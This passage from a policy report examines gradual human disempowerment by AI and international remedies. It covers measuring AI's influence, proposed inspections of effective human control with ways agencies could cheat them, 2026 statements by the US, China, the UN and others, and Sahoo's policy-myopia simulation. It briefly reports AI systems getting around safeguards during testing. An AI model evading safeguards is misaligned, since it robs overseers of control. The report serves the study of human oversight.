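Such a treaty would not need every country to join. In the earlier example of five equally reluctant countries, each delegates only while at least two others do. If three stopped together, each of the other two would have just one rival still delegating, so they would stop as well. The agreement would hold if one country insisted on delegating, but not if two did. Real countries are less equal, and a holdout as powerful as the United States or China might put as much pressure on the rest as several smaller ones.

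How many countries need to agree also depends on the kind of decision. Two hostile neighbours with no other enemies could relieve most of the pressure to automate their missile defences by agreeing with each other. Relieving pressure from investors would require agreement from most of the places where they could move their money. A country that wants to keep people in its tax office hardly needs anyone else's agreement, because tax offices face little foreign competition.

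### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible remedies into four kinds: measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control, and aligning whole systems with human interests. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of the most widely consumed content people still create, and how many people have close relationships with AI. Their political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They would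 also watch activities such as lobbying, where AI could help turn economic power into political power.

Besides human oversight, they suggest that governments could stop AI systems from owning assets or trading in certain markets, and could tax AI revenue progressively to subsidise human work in important fields. For example, a hospital might receive money for each doctor who regularly reads scans without AI. Such limits usually make a country poorer, so they need international agreement more than the other remedies do.

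They propose strengthening human control through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and rules requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable to people. Such a rule could have stopped the tax code in the earlier example from growing until only AI could apply it. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests in negotiations too fast for people to follow, although the person would then depend on one more AI system. They warn that giving voters more power might not be enough, because AI-made culture could influence what voters want.

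The idea of aligning whole systems is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep the economy, the state and culture serving people, but they think the field still lacks a convincing picture of success. Governments cannot write a treaty around a goal nobody can describe clearly, so an agreement in the next few years would probably have to consist of measurements and limits.

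### Measuring AI's influence

Governments already collect a few relevant figures. Statistical offices publish labour's share of national income. The US Census Bureau and the European Union's statistical office regularly ask firms whether they use AI. In 2025, the United Nations adopted rules for national accounts that call for countries to record investment in AI separately from other software. Some AI companies publish the share of their code that AI writes, and Anthropic publishes how often its users hand over complete tasks. But no statistical office appears to publish AI's share of GDP or of major corporate decisions.

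AI's share of GDP could also be misleading, because it depends on what AI costs. Suppose the tax office pays $60,000 a year for each official and $10 million for its AI. In the third stage, when 4,000 officials remain but no longer make the decisions, AI accounts for only 4% of this spending. In the fourth stage, when 300 officials remain and AI makes nearly every decision, its share is 36%. If the supplier then halves its price, AI's share drops to 22%, even though nobody has regained any control.

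The fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes would be a more direct measure. But if a board approves whatever its AI system recommends, a statistician has to judge whether the board or the AI made the decision. If the statistician counts whoever signed as the decision-maker, the fraction could stay at zero while AI ran the company.

### Checking whether a person could have refused

The same difficulty would affect any treaty to keep humans in charge. A limit on AI chips is easier to verify, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and 100,000 of these chips use about as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. A country might still hide some chips, but it would have trouble hiding a large data centre.

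Human control leaves much less physical evidence. A navy could show inspectors a ship on which an officer confirms every shot, then switch the weapons to automatic after they left. In an office, inspectors might see an official sign 200 assessments a day without learning whether the official could have refused any. One agency might thank an official for rejecting a bad assessment, while another might cut the official's bonus for missing a quota as a result. If the AI were nearly always right, the two agencies' records would look almost the same.

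Governments have good reason to distrust promises they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

Limiting chips would slow AI in general, but it would not solve this problem. A tax office needs little computing power, so a country with few chips could still hand over its taxes, courts and welfare payments to AI. Human control therefore has to be tested separately. The tests in this table are proposals, and partly extend the checks that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends for banks.

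| Proposed test | What inspectors would record | How an agency could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often people change or reject the AI's proposals, especially in important cases | Tell staff to reject some trivial ones |
| Time per decision | Whether people have time to read the file | Leave files open on the screen |
| Planted errors | How many deliberately wrong proposals people catch | Warn staff about the test |
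| Drill without AI | How much of its normal work the agency can do with the AI switched off | Keep one trained team just for drills |
| Treatment of refusals | What happened to the pay and careers of people who rejected proposals | Put pressure on staff informally |

Officials may rarely override an AI because it is excellent or because nobody is reading its assessments. Inspectors can tell which by planting errors. Suppose they hide 20 wrong assessments among thousands of real ones and require officials to catch at least 18. Officials who normally catch half of all errors would pass only about once in 5,000 tests.

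Drills would test whether an agency could take its work back from AI, which matters most for passive loss of control. An agency that switched its AI off for one week a year would give up about 2% of the AI's benefits, and it would find out which skills it had lost while some of its retired staff could still teach them. European Union banks must already plan how to leave an essential technology supplier, but they can plan to move to another supplier instead of returning the work to people.

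Armed forces would be the hardest to inspect. Few generals would let a rival see how they choose targets, and a failed drill would reveal how badly their army fought without AI. Tax offices and courts could open their records more easily, but they have less need of a treaty. The pressure to hand decisions to AI is therefore strongest in some of the institutions where it is hardest to check whether a country has kept its promise not to.

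### The international statements of 2026

The United States and China have given different accounts of what their presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

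China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should cooperate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This aim is much broader than the agreement between both leaders that Bessent described, and Xinhua attributes it only to Xi. Its account does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work.

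Even Bessent's version would allow a lot of delegation. He did not define a major operation, and a general could launch one personally and then let AI choose its thousand targets. In September the two governments had also agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). That channel could be valuable if a drone fired by mistake, but passive loss of control may not produce any incident to discuss.

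On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline.

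Guterres also said that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He was describing power moving from states to a few companies and people, not gradual disempowerment. The next day he told the Security Council that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions, including any decision to use nuclear weapons. He again called for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

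France had published its own statement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but have set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

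Countries without a leading AI industry had made a similar attempt in September, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By its release, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the Finnish president's office in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

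| Statement | What it mainly covers | Does it address gradual handover? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China, American account | Human involvement in major military operations | Only in the military |
| US–China, Chinese account | Safety risks and human control of AI in general | Possibly, but it gives no details |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Testing and oversight of advanced models, and control over the use of force | Only in the use of force |
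| Paris Call | Testing models and sharing alerts about incidents | No |
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Testing and oversight of frontier models | No |

The most direct response to gradual handover comes from two campaign texts, neither of which binds any government. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* warns of AI replacing people "in most jobs and decision-making roles". Its supporters want humans to have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI systems, which is close to the distinction between formal and effective control. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), also about keeping humans in charge, has support from groups that seldom campaign together, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

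### Why visible crises come first

At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But they have mostly responded to dangers that people can see. Guterres cited recent outages and cyberattacks, and the Finnish–Norwegian call refers to AI systems that got around safeguards during testing.

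Sahoo argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026) that this habit could itself cause people to lose control. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises before slow, structural risks. "Post-AGI" means after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Sahoo expects AI systems at that point to determine what governments and the public notice, and to favour whatever holds attention.

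The argument is that governments first shift money and staff towards whatever is causing outrage, then lose the people who could work on slower problems. AI systems then keep following the values that people gave them years earlier, and nobody has the expertise to change them. For example, a ministry might have ten analysts whose job is to check whether public agencies could still work without AI. After a cyberattack closes several hospitals, the minister moves six of them to the emergency team. Three more are moved after a blackout the next year, and the last one resigns. When someone later asks whether the tax office could run without AI, nobody in the ministry knows how to find out.

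Sahoo also simulated the process. Without safeguards, people's ability to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With safeguards such as ways to challenge AI decisions and budgets that give more weight to serious problems, this took 25 to 35 years. The safeguards eventually failed because using them required the skills people were losing. These timespans depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for any real government. An extra ten years or more could be very valuable if people used the time to find a better solution.

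Governments sometimes act on slow dangers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. But British scientists had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica two years earlier, which gave the public a dramatic image of the danger, and companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals. There is no comparable image of humans losing control to AI. Publishing the results of drills in which agencies work without AI might help, since a headline such as "Pension service paid 12% of claims on time without AI" would get public attention.

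Sahoo proposes keeping the news from disrupting long-term work. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of agencies that work on prevention, and people would have to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI could make them faster. Sahoo accepts that this would be inefficient but considers it necessary to keep people able to govern. A country could sustain the proposal more easily if its rivals adopted it too.

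### The leading countries or many slower ones

An agreement between the United States and China would do the most to relieve military pressure. It would need only two signatories at first, and other countries could no longer point to an American or Chinese robot army as a reason to build their own. But both governments want to win the competition. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

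A military agreement would also leave both countries free to automate their companies and ministries, and it would do little for people elsewhere. Americans and Chinese officials might stay in charge of their AI while everyone else depended on their decisions.

A large group of slower countries could not end the rivalry between the leading countries, but its members could stop competing with one another and set conditions for companies that wanted to sell to them. Macron has argued that AI companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. The same approach could protect human control. Suppose settling an insurance claim costs $20 with AI alone and $50 with AI and a careful human reviewer. If every insurer selling in the group's countries had to provide the reviewer, foreign firms could not undercut local ones by leaving the reviewer out. Regulators could check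 compliance by buying policies and submitting test claims. Outside the group, however, firms could still compete by offering the $20 service.

At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley supported another condition, a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. The switch would give Barbados formal control, but to have effective control it would also need people or other systems that could take over the models' work.

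The larger obstacle is that many countries that have been slower to adopt AI want to catch up. The summit mainly called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Finland's government also stressed sharing AI's benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Several countries behind the September call, such as Norway and the Netherlands, are already among the heaviest users of AI. These governments share an interest in safe models and reliable access to them, but not necessarily in delegating less to AI.

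Tax policy offers a precedent for an agreement among many countries. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. If a multinational company paid only 9% in one country, others could collect the missing 6 points, so countries would gain little by undercutting the rest. But in 2025, after American politicians threatened retaliatory taxes, the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules.

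The United States could put similar pressure on countries that restricted its AI companies. Slower countries might therefore do better to start with measures that cost foreign companies nothing, such as running joint drills and training tax assessors or judges they could lend to one another. Each country would benefit from these even if the leading countries never joined.
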